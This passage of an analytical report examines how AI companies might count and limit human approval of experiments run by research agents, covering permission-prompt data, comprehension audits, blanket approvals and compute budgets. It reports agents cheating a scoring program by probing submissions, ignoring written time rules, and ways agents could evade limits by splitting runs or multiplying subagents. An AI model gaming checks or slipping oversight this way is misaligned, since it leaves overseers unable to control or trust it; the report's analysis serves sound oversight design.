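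Some teams may prefer to treat silence as consent. For example, an agent posts its plan at 18:00 and says it will start at 20:00 unless someone objects. A named person receives the plan, has all the information and could say no. But if nobody answers, there is no decision to record, and no way to tell whether the person liked the plan or had gone home without reading it. A run launched this way has no approval. A team that wants it to count can ask the person to press a button, which takes a second. Claude Code doesn't treat silence as consent when its automated reviewer has repeatedly blocked an agent and there is no person to ask. It ends the process.

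### How much attention an approval gets

Clicking to approve an action is stronger evidence of human approval than not objecting, but sometimes only slightly stronger. Anthropic has published several figures on how Claude Code users respond when the agent asks for permission or presents a plan, and how often they turn these questions off.

| Measure | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users accept | March 2026 | 93% |
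| Permission prompts that users accept | August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | August 2026 | 39% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, newer users | February 2026 | about 20% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with 750 sessions | February 2026 | over 40% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | August 2026 | 25% |
| Users who have bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | August 2026 | 62% |

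Even careful users might accept 97% of commands, because most are harmless. A better test of care is whether people refuse dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

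The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual about the damage. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

A rough calculation shows that such a click barely lowers the share of dangerous commands. If ten in every 1,000 commands are dangerous, people who behave like the testers approve 8.6 of the ten. If they also approve 97% of the other 990, or about 960 safe commands, dangerous commands make up 0.89% of what they approve, compared with 1% of all commands. At the rate for long sessions, the figure is 0.98%. This calculation mixes data from testers and ordinary users, but the result would be similar for any catch rate that low.

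Most of these clicks on permission prompts wouldn't count as approvals of experiments. A prompt asking whether the agent may run a certain script usually shows the command but not the research question, the number of runs or the cost, so it fails the information condition. A plan can include all of these. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them and use their power to refuse, but doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

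One weakness of plans is that the agent wrote them. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, analyzing data for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end a program that advised farms.

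Participants faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. Each had two defensible answers, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that answer, leave the data alone and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to switch away from a side they had already taken, so the result probably doesn't come only from people who had no opinion.

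A separate coin flip set which final recommendation the agent would favor. This had a smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

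Fifty people is a small sample, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither seems likely to explain a gap as large as 86% versus 50%. Because both answers were defensible, the trial can't show how often people would approve a bad experiment. It does show that a person with full information and real power to refuse can still end up making the choice the agent favored. Pistillo and colleagues similarly conclude that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision. If all of a company's agents favored the same line of research, hundreds of properly recorded approvals could reflect that preference without any of the approvers noticing.

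### Approval without comprehension

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They argue that agents can produce more work than people can read long before that work becomes too advanced for people to understand, which researchers have long worried about. A person who doesn't know what an agent has produced is less likely to notice a faked test or a wrong assumption. If the flaw ends up in a trained model, people may never detect it, and fixing it means training again. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

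Bodkin and colleagues studied how people review code in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use. It fell to 46% for other changes, so something besides AI-written code must also be reducing it, although some AI use leaves no trace. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes with any formal human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% when counting only projects active throughout the period. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, and companies' private code may differ. But one would expect such a decline if reviewers had more code to read and no extra time to read it.

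The comprehension audit is a proposed test, similar to an oral examination, of whether people understood the research they approved. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. Between them, they must know the design, the code's behavior and the research process in depth, and be familiar with the findings and the analysis. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often nobody can. The auditors disregard anything the contributors learned after approving the work.

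The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until someone fixes the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no discipline, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to cheat.

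Auditors can check only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick $n$ at random, the probability of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits in a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. No developer has yet piloted the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules need to be tried in practice.

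A good argument for formal approval is that it makes a specific person responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay about the risk of a "responsibility gap", in which AI agents do the research and no human is clearly responsible when errors cause harm. A recorded approval gives investigators a person to question, even if that person barely read the plan. It may also make the person read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

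Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they couldn't understand or control. Someone who has to approve 200 plans a day is in that position, because they would be on record as the approver even though the fault would lie with whoever set the workload.

The practical part of the reply is stronger. A company can count approvals automatically, whereas testing understanding takes people's time. Meta's project lasted 31 days and completed 1,252 runs. A 90-minute examination on each run would take 1,878 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Quicker checks are easy to defeat. For example, if an approval counted only after the plan had been open for two minutes, people would leave it open while they did something else.

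A perfunctory approval should therefore count if it meets the six conditions. Excluding it would require someone to judge the approver's state of mind for every experiment, and the resulting number would be impossible to check. Because perfunctory approvals count, the unapproved share is a minimum estimate of the share of experiments that went ahead without an informed human decision, leaving aside real decisions that nobody recorded. The true share may be much higher.

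Audits could help estimate how much the share of experiments without informed approval exceeds the reported unapproved share. Suppose a company reports an unapproved share of 40%, and random audits find that a quarter of the approved work was not understood by anyone responsible for it. A quarter of the remaining 60% is 15%, so about 55% of the experiments had no informed approval. This estimate is approximate because an audit covers a whole piece of research, while the reported share may be based on single runs. Mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones would also test whether approvers are paying attention, and would take less work than an audit.

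## Batch approvals and blanket approvals

In the duplicate-removal study, the researcher gave a batch approval, approving a fixed list of 24 named runs with one decision. The researcher would have given a blanket approval by telling the agent to run any small tests of the training data it liked until Friday. A blanket approval covers a class of future experiments that nobody has named yet.

A batch approval covers the runs on a list, while a blanket approval covers any run that fits a description. The batch list is complete before the first run starts, so the approver had the chance to read every item. Under a blanket approval, the items don't exist yet, so even a careful approver can read only the description.

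The agent can describe the list instead of writing it out, as long as anyone who wrote it out would get the same training runs. "Both versions of the data at each of these six learning rates" meets this condition because it always gives the same twelve runs. "Any learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.01" doesn't, because it leaves open which learning rates the agent will use.

A list can also be too long for a person to check. Suppose a plan has six settings with ten possible values each, and the agent may run any 50 of the million combinations. Reading the full list at one line per second would take more than 11 days. It makes more sense to treat this as a blanket approval, and to call something a batch only if a person could realistically have checked what was in it. A thousand runs that differ only in their random seed would count as a batch, because one line describes them all.

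### What a blanket approval needs to specify

A hypothetical blanket approval lets agents on the data team train models of up to 100 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on three named datasets, to compare ways of filtering text. Until 31 March, they may launch up to 200 runs in total, each using at most 30 GPU-hours. The team lead signs the approval and can withdraw it at any time.

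The class of experiment an approval covers is the hardest part to write. The team lead judged the experiments by their purpose, such as "comparing ways of filtering text", but a scheduler can't check that. It can easily check a limit such as "training runs under 30 GPU-hours", but that limit also allows experiments the team lead never thought about. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that could design new kinds of model. Both might launch short training runs, so the approval needs to state a purpose as well as a technical limit.

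It can also list exclusions. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as starting large training runs or weakening the oversight of agents. They report that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which.

The models and data matter because equal amounts of computing can carry very different risks. Thirty GPU-hours spent training a new 100-million-parameter model produce something small and weak, but the same 30 GPU-hours of extra training on the company's most capable model could change how it behaves. One danger that Pistillo and colleagues describe is an agent using company computing to improve its own hacking skills, and an approval for "any model" might cover that. The approval should also name fixed versions of the datasets, or an agent could add data without breaking the approval's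 terms.

An approval that sets no maximum number of runs can cover any amount of work. An agent that completes 12 five-minute runs an hour, as in autoresearch, could launch 25,920 of them in 90 days on a single chip. If the approval were limited to 200 runs, the agent would have to ask for another after about 17 hours.

An agent can get around the size limit by splitting a very large run into smaller ones. For example, it could train for 30 GPU-hours, save the model, and start the next run from the saved copy. Ten such runs equal one run of 300 GPU-hours, so the limit should apply to the whole chain. If an approval mainly limits total computing, it is a pre-authorized compute budget.

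The simplest way to limit an approval is to set an expiry date, but some events should end it early, such as an answer to the research question or an upgrade to the agents. An upgrade should end it because the team lead who signed was judging the earlier agents, and a stronger model might design experiments that the earlier ones couldn't.

The terms must also specify who may use the approval. If an agent can pass it on to agents it starts, and each of twenty agents gets its own allowance of 200 runs, they can launch 4,000 runs in total.

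Withdrawing an approval works only if the scheduler then rejects new jobs. Jobs still in the queue lose their approval because they haven't launched. Runs that have already started keep it, but a person can still stop them.

A company with many teams would need a register of its batch and blanket approvals. Chan and colleagues propose similar "AI permission lists", which set out what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including no approval. If a company kept every dated version of its register, an auditor could look up which approval was in force when a run started.

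### Four examples

Under the individual rule, a run counts as approved only if its approval names that run alone. The named-run rule also counts runs covered by batch approvals, and the class rule adds those covered by blanket approvals. The table applies each rule to four cases and counts each run separately.

| Case | Individual rule | Named-run rule | Class rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves a list of 50 runs | unapproved | approved | approved |
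| A person approves ranges and the agent picks the points | unapproved | unapproved | approved |
| "Evaluations need no approval" | unapproved | unapproved | unapproved, though some would disagree |
| A project approval still in use after the question has changed | unapproved | unapproved | depends on the wording |

In the first case, the agent lists 50 runs with their settings, data and expected cost, and a researcher approves them all. A supporter of the individual rule could object that people pay less attention as they read down a list. If the 37th run modifies the company's main model and the other 49 train a small one, a tired researcher may miss it. This is a good reason to restrict what a batch can contain, for example to runs that address the same question and use the same model. It is a weaker reason to reject batches altogether, since reading 50 similar runs together is probably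 easier than answering 50 separate prompts.

In the second case, the researcher approves a sweep of at most 50 runs, with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 on either of two datasets, and the agent picks each point after seeing the earlier results. This is a blanket approval if the unit is the run, but an individual approval if the unit is the sweep, because a person set the ranges and the maximum number of runs in advance. The distinction matters because the agent's choice of points can affect the finding, even though the model, the data and the maximum cost are fixed and no learning rate in the range is more dangerous than another. For example, the agent could try 40 learning rates on one dataset and 10 on the other, which would give the first a better chance of producing the top score. A researcher who had seen the list of runs beforehand could have noticed the imbalance.

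The policy "Evaluations need no approval" is an exemption rather than a blanket approval, because it has no named approver, limits or end date. Evaluations launched under it are therefore unapproved even under the class rule. One could object that a manager decided that evaluations carry little risk and could have decided otherwise, as with a blanket approval. The policy would become a blanket approval if the manager signed it, listed the benchmarks, and added a cap and an expiry date.

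The limits matter because the same exemption covers a school mathematics test and the safety tests a company uses to decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues include access to evaluation suites among the permissions they want governments to track. The exemption can also change the count substantially. In the duplicate-removal study, 12 of the 36 runs had no approval, and six of those were evaluations, so treating the exemption as an approval would lower the unapproved share from 33% to 17%.

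In the fourth case, the work gradually drifts from what a person approved. In January, a team lead approves six months of small experiments on whether removing duplicate documents improves performance on school mathematics. By March, the agents are removing documents that are only similar. In April they start rewriting badly written ones, and by May they are generating new mathematics problems. Each change follows sensibly from the last, so comparing each run with the one before it would not reveal the drift.

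Runs should be compared with the original wording of the approval. Removing similar documents arguably fits that wording, but generating new problems doesn't, so the May runs are unapproved under every rule. If the team lead had approved something as vague as "improving the training data", all the runs would fit, the class rule would count them as approved, and the count would not show that the work had drifted.

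There is no decision to record, even though the team lead may have read weekly summaries and been pleased with the new direction. It would be reasonable to say the lead supported the work, but not objecting to it isn't the same as approving it. A one-line amendment in April would have provided a decision to record.

### Surveillance and animal research

Two public systems use approvals of this kind and publish figures both for the authorizations and for what people do under them.

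Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. Each year the government asks a special court to approve the categories of information it wants, such as counterterrorism, and its procedures for choosing targets. The court doesn't approve individual targets. To target people inside the United States, or Americans abroad, the agencies generally need a separate order for each target, based on evidence about that target.

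The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports the figures every year. The latest report, ODNI (2026), covers 2025. It came out on 1 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 orders | 1 | 2 | 3, including one refusal |
| Section 702 targets (estimated) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
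| Individual orders | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Targets of individual orders (estimated) | 759 | 602 | 606 |

In 2025 there were about 175,000 targets for each Section 702 order that the court approved, compared with about two for each individual order. The first figure is rough because approvals last up to a year, so some of the 2025 targets fell under orders from 2024. It also depends on how approvals are counted. ODNI counts the court's orders, but the office that runs the federal courts counts certifications, each of which sets out a category of information. One of the two approving orders in 2025 covered three topics and the other covered one. If each topic had its own certification, the courts' office would count four approvals, and the ratio would halve.

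The court sometimes refuses. In February 2025 it rejected a new category for drug trafficking because two agencies' rules for handling Americans' information left out a stricter legal standard. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April. In January the court had refused an individual application because the evidence didn't show that a foreign power was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities to be watched. Someone asked for a blanket approval can refuse because of the general rules, as the court did in February, but not because of the facts of a case, since there are no cases to examine yet.

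The surveillance report also describes a real batch approval. The FBI has a tool that runs many searches of Section 702 data at once if they share a justification. An FBI attorney must approve every use of the tool, whatever its size, and each search counts separately. In the year to November 2025, the total was 3,486 approved searches. If even one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as concerning Americans, partly to ensure that it applies the stricter rules for such searches wherever they are needed. An AI company could likewise send the whole list of 50 runs to the person who approves work on its main model if any run uses that model.

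British animal research relies on project licences, which contain most of the terms that a blanket approval needs. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires a licence to specify a programme of work, the procedures it allows and the kinds of animal. The licence must also name its holder and state that they are responsible for the programme. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Operation of ASPA* requires applicants to give the number of animals. A licence lasts at most five years, according to the University of Edinburgh. The regulator can suspend or revoke a licence. Anyone who carries out a procedure also needs a personal licence.

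Researchers in Great Britain completed 2,537,507 procedures on living animals in 2025 (Hobson, 2026, *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025*). Licence holders filed 2,690 yearly returns (Home Office, 2026, *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025*), an average of about 940 procedures per return.

As with counts of AI experiments, this figure depends heavily on the unit. The Home Office's *User guide to annual statistics of scientific procedures on living animals* (2025) explains that each animal in a study counts as one procedure, so a study of 40 mice adds 40. Breeding genetically altered animals counts too, and made up 48% of the total. Without it, the figure would be about 490 per return.

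The British system also provides evidence about drift. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit (2026), which issues the licences, granted 472 new project licences in 2024 and made 905 amendments to project licences. Amendments are evidently routine, yet 68 of the 146 breaches the unit confirmed that year were failures to keep to a project licence. The main causes included people not understanding what the licence allowed and exceeding limits such as the permitted number of procedures.

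Establishments reported 137 of the 146 breaches themselves, and audits found only four. A system like this depends heavily on people admitting mistakes, and the number of unreported breaches is unknown. An AI company shouldn't rely on agents to report their own drift when the scheduler could check most of the limits before each run.

In these systems people make the individual choices, whereas an AI agent working under a blanket approval makes them itself. Before collecting a foreign target's messages, US agencies must make a separate decision about each phone number or email address and explain it in writing. The Justice Department then reviews every targeting decision by the National Security Agency. In British laboratories, a licensed person carries out each procedure. Comparing the number of actions per approval can therefore be misleading. Agency staff had to justify each of the 350,000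 targets covered by the court's two approvals, but it's possible that no person ever looked at any of the 200 runs covered by one team lead's approval.

### Should blanket approvals count?

The best argument for counting these runs as approved is that the approver made a real decision about risk, and probably a better one than they would have made run by run. In an hour, the team lead could review each of the 200 runs for 18 seconds, or use the whole hour to decide which models, data and sizes to allow. The short reviews would probably get worse over the hour, just as the professional testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Software can also enforce the limits on every run.

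Sometimes individual approval is impossible. At the end of 2024, the British regulator's licensing team had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time inspectors. To approve that year's 2.64 million procedures one at a time, each inspector would have had to decide on about 1,300 every working day. Inspectors instead decided on licences and amendments, about 170 a year each. The regulator allows 40 working days to review a new project application, or 55 if it is complex.

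The main argument against counting blanket approval as human approval is that nobody judged the particular run. The team lead decided that experiments of this kind were acceptable, not that the 143rd was worth doing or that its design was sound. An approved class also reflects only the dangers the approver thought of. Pistillo and colleagues similarly point out that the AI systems companies use to block risky actions stop only what someone has defined as risky. An agent with its own goals could design experiments to fit the wording of the approval. Runs that are harmless individually may also add up to something a person would have wanted to discuss, such as a new training method for the company's next model.

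One approval can also cover an unlimited number of experiments. If a director signed a statement that agents may run any experiment they consider useful, the unapproved share would immediately fall to zero under the class rule, with no change in what the agents do. Requiring limits and an expiry date helps, but a company could still set the limits too high for any agent to reach.

The arguments in favor are good reasons for a company to use blanket approvals, but an approval has to concern a known experiment, and a blanket approval covers a class of runs. The company should therefore report runs under a blanket approval on a separate line, between runs that a person approved by name and runs with no approval, and publish the approval's terms next to the number. Readers can then calculate the share under either rule. If a company publishes only one share, it should use the named-run rule,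 because a director's signature on a blanket approval would leave that share unchanged.

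## Pre-authorized compute budgets

The team lead's blanket approval allowed 200 runs of at most 30 GPU-hours each, so together they could use at most 6,000 GPU-hours. A pre-authorized compute budget sets that total directly. The team lead tells the agents that they may use 6,000 GPU-hours on experiments of their choice, and they need a new decision only when they have used up the budget or want to launch a single run above a fixed size.

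The approver sets how much compute the agents may use and lets them choose the experiments. Since nobody has named the individual runs, they count as unapproved under the named-run rule. Under the class rule, they count as approved until the budget runs out, because the budget is a blanket approval.

A company can set the budget in GPU-hours, dollars or operations (individual calculations by the chips). GPU-hours are easy to read from the scheduler's records, but moving the agents to faster chips gives them more computation per hour without anyone deciding to enlarge the budget. A dollar budget likewise buys more computation when prices fall. A budget in operations avoids both problems, but someone has to estimate how many operations each experiment uses. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, but a badly written program might get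 only a quarter of that. For experiments, GPU-hours on a named type of chip are probably the most practical choice.

### Per-run limits and total limits

Suppose agents may launch any run of up to 30 GPU-hours without asking. An agent wants to compare 400 recipes for mixing training data, using one 24-GPU-hour run for each. Every run is under the limit, so the agent can use 9,600 GPU-hours without asking. With a total limit of 1,000 GPU-hours, it could launch only 41 runs (984 GPU-hours) before having to ask.

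A total limit on its own has the opposite weakness, because the agent can spend nearly all of it on one run.

| Study | GPU-hours | Per-run limit of 30 | Total limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs of 24 GPU-hours | 720 | never asks | never asks |
| 400 runs of 24 GPU-hours | 9,600 | never asks | asks before run 42 |
| 1 run of 900 GPU-hours | 900 | asks before launch | never asks |

A person may well want to review the 900-GPU-hour run before it starts, even though the budget covers it, because a larger run can produce a more capable model and a mistake in it wastes more compute. A company that wants to be asked about both of the larger studies needs both limits.

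The scope of the total also matters. If every study gets its own 1,000 GPU-hours, the agent can divide the 400 recipes into ten studies of 40 that use 960 GPU-hours each, and it again uses 9,600 without asking. Setting the budget for a team or a month of work makes this harder.

In the duplicate-removal study, the researcher could have granted 400 GPU-hours instead of approving a plan. The original 24 runs use 312, which leaves 88. Testing one higher learning rate on both versions of the data takes 52, including evaluations. At midnight the agent could have tried one of its three higher rates, but would have had to wait until morning for the other two.

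### Refills, sharing and charges

A compute budget that refills automatically limits how fast agents use compute, but not the total they use over time. With one approval, a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours a week allows 52,000 in a year. Requiring a person to approve each refill creates 52 chances a year to review what the last 1,000 GPU-hours produced. The terms also have to cover unused compute. If it carries over, an agent could accumulate ten weeks' allowance and launch one run of 10,000 GPU-hours, unless there is also a per-run limit. If it expires, agents that try to use their full allowance may fill the last day of each week with pointless runs.

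Fixed hardware also limits how fast agents can use compute. In *Into the Unknown*, agents working on problems that need GPUs get a machine with eight of them, and each session runs with no time limit until the agent ends it. The machine can supply at most 192 GPU-hours a day, but the total has no cap.

Several agents can share one budget. That lets them put most of the computing into whichever idea looks best, though one agent could use up the whole budget overnight. Two agents may both see that 100 GPU-hours remain and each submit a job that needs 80. To prevent this, the scheduler has to reserve the GPU-hours when an agent submits a job, before it starts.

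A subagent's budget should come out of its parent agent's budget. Otherwise each new subagent would increase the total budget, just as it can increase the number of runs under a blanket approval. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for examining long agent sessions, notes that one agent may delegate work to hundreds of subagents.

Telling a subagent not to use any compute isn't enough to enforce a budget. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 sessions in which agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. One agent noticed unexpected changes in its code, suspected a subagent, and later told new subagents to do analysis only, without editing files or launching runs. This effectively set their compute budget to zero, but a subagent could ignore the instruction. A scheduler could enforce the budget by refusing the subagent's jobs.

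Agents also misjudge how much compute a run will need, so the scheduler can protect the budget by reserving the most a job could use. A job on eight GPUs with a four-hour limit reserves 32 GPU-hours, and if it finishes in three hours, the scheduler returns the unused eight GPU-hours to the budget. If the job reaches its time limit, the scheduler stops it, and the agent may have used 32 GPU-hours and learned nothing. Letting a nearly finished run continue is often sensible, but an agent that regularly underestimates would then get more compute than anyone approved.

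Failed runs used about a tenth of the job-hours at Meta, so a budget based only on successful runs would have run out early.

A budget for experiments may leave out the cost of running the agents (inference). By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. At $3 per GPU-hour, $600 would buy 200 GPU-hours of experiments. All 36 runs in the duplicate-removal study would cost about $1,400, so a heavy user's agents could cost five times as much in a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but inference is still too large to leave out of the budget.

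Agents can also shift compute between training and thinking. Several agents in Prime Intellect's sessions checked an idea in a small simulation before starting a training run, which often gave them a better understanding of the problem. A budget that counted only training would leave out this extra thinking.

*EvalResearchBench* (2026), a test of how well agents design evaluations, gives each agent three hours, $100 for its own inference and a separate $100 for testing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used a single spending limit in a similar test. According to Prime Intellect, METR capped each of six agents at five days and $10,000, including the cost of GPUs. If an agent used eight GPUs for all five days at $3 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $2,900 and leave $7,100 for inference. A single limit is simpler, but separate limits are better for counting experiments because,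 under a single limit, an agent could buy many more experiments with the same approval if the price of inference fell by half.

### What people decided in three projects

In the Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem, the two models, the three datasets and the scoring method before the agents began. They ran nine agents in parallel for five days and gave each its own loosely described direction, because agents without one tended to converge on the same few ideas. They prescribed no workflow, and the agents decided what to train and when.

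Wen and colleagues report the $18,000 as the project's cost, not as a limit set in advance. According to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, the sum covered the agents' inference as well as the training, so only part of it paid for experiments. The choice of models did more than this sum to limit the size of each run. The larger model had only four billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. In effect, people had set a rough per-run limit and a length of time, but no overall limit.

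One resource, submissions to the scoring program, was explicitly unlimited, and the agents used this to cheat. They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which let them work out the correct labels for the examples they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict limit, roughly ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed this kind of cheating. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated. A compute budget could have the same weakness, since it limits how much compute agents use without changing what they are trying to do.

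The project also provides some evidence that budgets suit research better than batch approvals do. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents made much worse progress. Many ideas that sounded good didn't work, and committing to them wasted compute that the agents would otherwise have redirected after early bad results. The team drew these observations from development logs and did not confirm them at full scale. A person approving batches could also revise the list after each round, but the agents would have to wait.

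Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set budgets in advance. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each took one question, one about controlling a language model's personality and the other about detecting when new data makes a model less accurate. Each agent had $3,000 for calls to Anthropic's models, separate GPU credits, and a deadline, and could check at any time how much of each was left.

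The papers' authors had written the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough to answer them. The agents then chose and ran hundreds of experiments. The original deadline was 120 hours. When the agents reported that they had finished but rated their own papers "Weak Reject", the researchers gave them another 24 hours, for six days in all. This refill depended on a person's decision, and Kirgis and colleagues recorded it along with every other intervention.

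The authors rejected both papers. One agent had used just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all of a $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It began to scale up its chosen method only after using most of the money. Budget size is therefore a poor guide to how much agents will spend.

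The agents also had written rules for using their time. One rule set aside 48 hours for exploring ideas, though a subagent could end this period early. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged such rules at first but later ignored them. The scheduler or the payment system therefore has to enforce any limit that matters.

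Prime Intellect gave its agents no opportunity to ask for approval. The opening instruction was to "never stop, never ask for input". People had set the goal of training a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They had also decided which parts of the code the agents could edit, how to verify a record, and that the agents would have no internet access. Each session had eight GPUs for up to eight days, or about 1,536 GPU-hours.

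For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three sessions. After about 24 hours, a person compared them and continued only the most promising one. Running three sessions for eight days would take 4,608 GPU-hours. Stopping two of them after a day reduces that to 1,920, and a person sees some results before approving most of the compute.

The extra time made a large difference for the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5. It started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. It had cut this to 3,010 steps after a day and eventually reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. Continuing that session was therefore an important research decision, even though nobody approved any of the experiments that followed.

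### Reporting the computing that agents control

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute their AI agents can allocate to experiments at the agents' own discretion. The measure would cover single agents and groups of agents that can coordinate, so a company could not make the amount look small by dividing it among a thousand agents. Companies would also report the agents' access to training runs and evaluation suites. They could send this information to the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence or include it in the safety reports that some laws already require.

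Pistillo and colleagues chose computing because it limits what research can achieve. They cite an interview in which the AI researcher Noam Brown estimated that a company with all the world's most brilliant people, but a hundredth of the computing, would probably make less progress than is being made today. They would report the amount of computing together with a rating, on a six-level scale, of how autonomously agents do each kind of research task. They consider the risk greatest where agents have both a lot of autonomy and a lot of resources.

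This measure can give a very different picture from a count. Suppose agents at one company launch 9,000 unapproved five-minute runs on single chips, using 750 GPU-hours in total, while agents at another launch ten unapproved runs of 10,000 GPU-hours each, using 100,000. The first company has 900 times as many unapproved experiments, but the second uses about 133 times as much compute on them and is probably the one to worry about. Weighting the unapproved share by GPU-hours would also show this, but only after the runs had happened, whereas a budget shows in advance how much compute agents could use without approval.

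Discretionary computing is also harder to distort by splitting or combining runs. A hundred small runs draw the same amount from a budget as one large run if they use the same total computing. Trivial tests add little to the figure, which answers the objection Pistillo and colleagues raise against ratios of human to AI activity.

The measure has its own definition problem, because agents usually have partial discretion. In Anthropic's project, one could count all of the computing as discretionary, because agents chose the runs, or none of it, because people chose the problem. The proposal doesn't settle this, because it refers both to agents pursuing "their own research directions" and to running experiments without human approval, and Anthropic's project fits only the second description. Counting all computing that agents can use without a further human decision would be easier to check,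 provided the company reports budgets tied to a human-chosen question separately from open-ended ones.

A budget is also an upper limit, and agents may use little of it. If companies reported only budgets, one with large, mostly unused budgets would look less cautious than one whose agents use all of their smaller budgets. Companies should publish both the amount granted and the amount used. An agent with standing permission to submit jobs but no stated budget can decide how to use all the compute its account can access, and the company should report that amount too.

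Neither figure shows how often a person made a decision. One grant of 100,000 GPU-hours provides the same discretionary computing as a hundred grants of 1,000, but the smaller grants give people a hundred chances to refuse. A count of approvals and runs captures that difference, so it is worth keeping alongside the compute totals. Outsiders would also need a way to check the amounts. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far was going to verify how much computing went to safety, but that check was removed from its scope partway through.

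### When only one kind of work has a limit

If a company limited only the computing that agents can use on its most capable model, an episode at OpenAI suggests that much of that computing would shift to other models. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop.

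These three figures make it possible to work out roughly how the computing was divided. If $A$ is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and $O$ is the allocation to all others, then

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \quad\text{so}\quad O \approx 2.9\,A$$

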